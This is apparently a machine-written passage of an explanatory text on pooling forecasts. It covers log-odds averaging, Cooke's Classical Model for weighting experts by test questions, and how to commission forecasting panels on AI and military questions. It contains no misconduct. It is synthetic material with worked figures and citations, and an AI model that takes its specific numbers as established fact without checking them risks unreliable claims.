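$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \sum_i w_i\,\text{logit}(p_i)$$

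Each *w* is the weight on one source, and the weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.2 for the panel and 0.4 for each of the others, the sum is

$$0.2(0) + 0.4(-0.847) + 0.4(-1.386) \approx -0.893$$

which converts back to a probability of about 29%. If the reader first lowers the panel's figure to 25%, in line with the poor record on transport, the result is about 25%. The weights are only illustrative, so it is worth varying them.

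| Weights: panel, trend, forecasters | Panel left at 50% | Panel lowered to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 29% | 25% |
| One-third each | 32% | 25% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 39% | 25% |

The weights hardly matter once the reader has corrected the panel's date, because the three sources then nearly agree, but they matter a good deal if the reader takes that date at face value. Correcting a source is a separate decision from giving it less weight. A panel whose dates are always ten years too early would deserve a large correction and then a high weight.

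A weighted average of the probabilities themselves gives 30%, almost the same as the log-odds method. The two methods differ more when one source gives a very low or very high figure. If one source gives 50% and another 1%, the plain average is 25.5%, but averaging the log-odds with equal weights gives about 9%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats this as an advantage because a very low probability has more influence on the result, but that is a drawback if the person who gave 1% was careless.

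Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the right formula for combining forecasts depends on how the sources are related. If the sources have independent evidence and the same starting point, the right formula multiplies their odds instead of averaging their log-odds. Starting from 50%, three independent sources that each give 20% would then combine to about 1.5%. A panel, a trend and a group of forecasters are rarely so independent, because the people involved read much of the same material. Averaging the log-odds with weights that add up to 1 is safer here, since three forecasts of 20% then give 20%.

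### When the trend is ahead of the panel

For AI capabilities, the correction may have to go the other way. Suppose a reader in May 2026 wanted to estimate the chance that, by the end of 2027, a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert 40 hours. METR had just measured an 80% success rate on tasks of 3.1 hours. That task length would reach about 22 hours by the deadline if it doubled every seven months, and more than 150 hours if it doubled every 3.5 months.

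The reader might put the chance of success at 20% if the slower pace holds and 90% if the faster one does. If the two paces are equally likely, the trend estimate is 55%. A plain average is correct here because, as Tammet and colleagues explain, only one of the two cases can apply.

Now suppose a panel gives 20% and scored forecasters give 25%. With the same weights as before, the combined figure is about 35%. But superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament even more than the experts did, so both human estimates may be too low. Raising them to 35% and 40% brings the combined figure to about 45%.

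The size of this correction is a guess, because the tournament's AI results all depended on the same surge in language models. A panel that has read about earlier underestimates may already have raised its forecasts, so the reader would be correcting them twice. The correction also doesn't apply to other subjects, since the Forecasting Research Institute found the same forecasters too optimistic about climate technology.

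### Weighting experts by test questions

A panel median gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, the Classical Model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers usually write 10 to 15 questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the experts do not know but the organisers can find out. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true answer should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, below the middle figure 50% of the time and below the high figure 95% of the time.

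The organisers then calculate two scores for each expert. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these percentages by at least as much as this expert did. Information measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, notes that some practitioners set it low enough to keep every expert in, which departs from the theory but has worked well in practice.

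Suppose two experts each answer ten questions with a range and a middle figure. The truth always falls inside Expert A's range, five times on each side of the middle figure, so A's accuracy score is about 0.55. Expert B gives narrower ranges, and the truth falls below them twice and above them three times. In the other five cases it falls inside B's range, three times below the middle figure and twice above it. B's accuracy score is about 0.014. Even if B's information score is twice as high as A's, A gets about 20 times as much weight.

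Organisers rarely know the outcomes of the forecasts they most want to check, so researchers calculate the experts' weights from some of the test questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. The weighted forecasts had a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 26 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted forecasts scored better in 42. Their statistical accuracy was slightly lower, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, but their ranges were much more informative.

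The weighted forecasts' middle figures also had about 39% less error than the average of the experts' own middle figures. Cooke and colleagues report this as a 65% reduction, but their ratio of 1.65 means that the average's error was 65% larger than the weighted forecasts' error. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights reduced the error by about 32%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which organisers can do without test questions.

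Cooke and colleagues tested whether some experts are better than others or just luckier. They randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members. Performance differed far more between experts in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so luck alone is not a plausible explanation.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the scoring rewards honest answers on each question and whether the method works on new questions. In Clemen's early check, which left out one question at a time, performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Cooke rightly objects that this check is biased, because leaving out a result shifts weight toward the experts who predicted it poorly. Suppose a coin lands heads and tails equally often, and one expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. With all the tosses counted,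 the experts deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert look better, so the combined probability of tails on the omitted toss falls to 32%.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits, because nobody has a reliable way to measure expertise. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that they suggest ten test questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. A reply also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) objects that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance. The later results support Cooke's view that weighting tends to help, although Cooke co-wrote both of the validation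 studies described above.

Weighting still doesn't help every group. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tried it on eight groups forecasting conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The best versions raised the typical combined score from 0.41 to between 0.50 and 0.60, mainly by narrowing the ranges. But some weighted groups' best estimates were less accurate than the typical individual's.

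The newest criticism matters most for AI. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the scoring treats the test questions as independent. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. When questions are related, a single surprise can make a good expert look incompetent. Scores on many AI benchmarks rise together, so an expert who misjudged one year's progress in language models could get most of the questions wrong.

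Cooke's method is therefore worth using when organisers can write at least ten varied test questions, as long as they publish the equally weighted result beside the weighted one. None of these studies shows that experts who do well on test questions make better 20-year forecasts.

### What to require when commissioning a panel

Anyone who pays for a panel on military or frontier AI should insist that some items can be checked within two or three years and bear on the long-range question. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such items with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. A defence ministry could ask supporters and critics of a weapons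 programme to do the same.

About 20 near-term items would be enough to reveal a serious bias. If a panel's median dates are well calibrated, about ten of the events should happen by those dates. If the items are independent, the chance that five or fewer will is about 2%. Items that all depend on one AI trend would provide much weaker evidence.

The wording should also let someone settle each item quickly. LEAP's question about Millennium Prize problems depends on a prize committee that waits at least two years. If the question had instead required a proof certified by a computer proof checker, the Riemann result would have settled it within a day.

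Experts should give probabilities for events and ranges for quantities. According to Sutherland's handbook, people's 90% ranges typically contain the right answer half the time or less. It recommends asking experts for the lowest and highest plausible values, then for their best estimate, and then how confident they are that the range contains the true value.

The organisers should save each expert's first answers and reasons before anyone sees feedback, and publish them without names. They should also give the same items on the same day to a comparison group of forecasters whose accuracy is scored, and record what a simple trend would predict.

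An accurate forecast is of little use if nobody reads it. Between 2010 and 2020, the US intelligence agencies' internal prediction market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people that were more accurate than traditional reports. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, cite one insider's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever used the forecasts. Of the 25 national security professionals they interviewed, 60% blamed bureaucratic politics and 56% a lack of interest in probabilities. An agency commissioning a panel should therefore say at the start which decision the forecast will inform and who will use it.

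The contract should also set a scoring date, name the scorer and fund the work, because the officials who ordered the forecast may have moved on by then. If the subject is classified, an official with access can score the items and publish only the totals.
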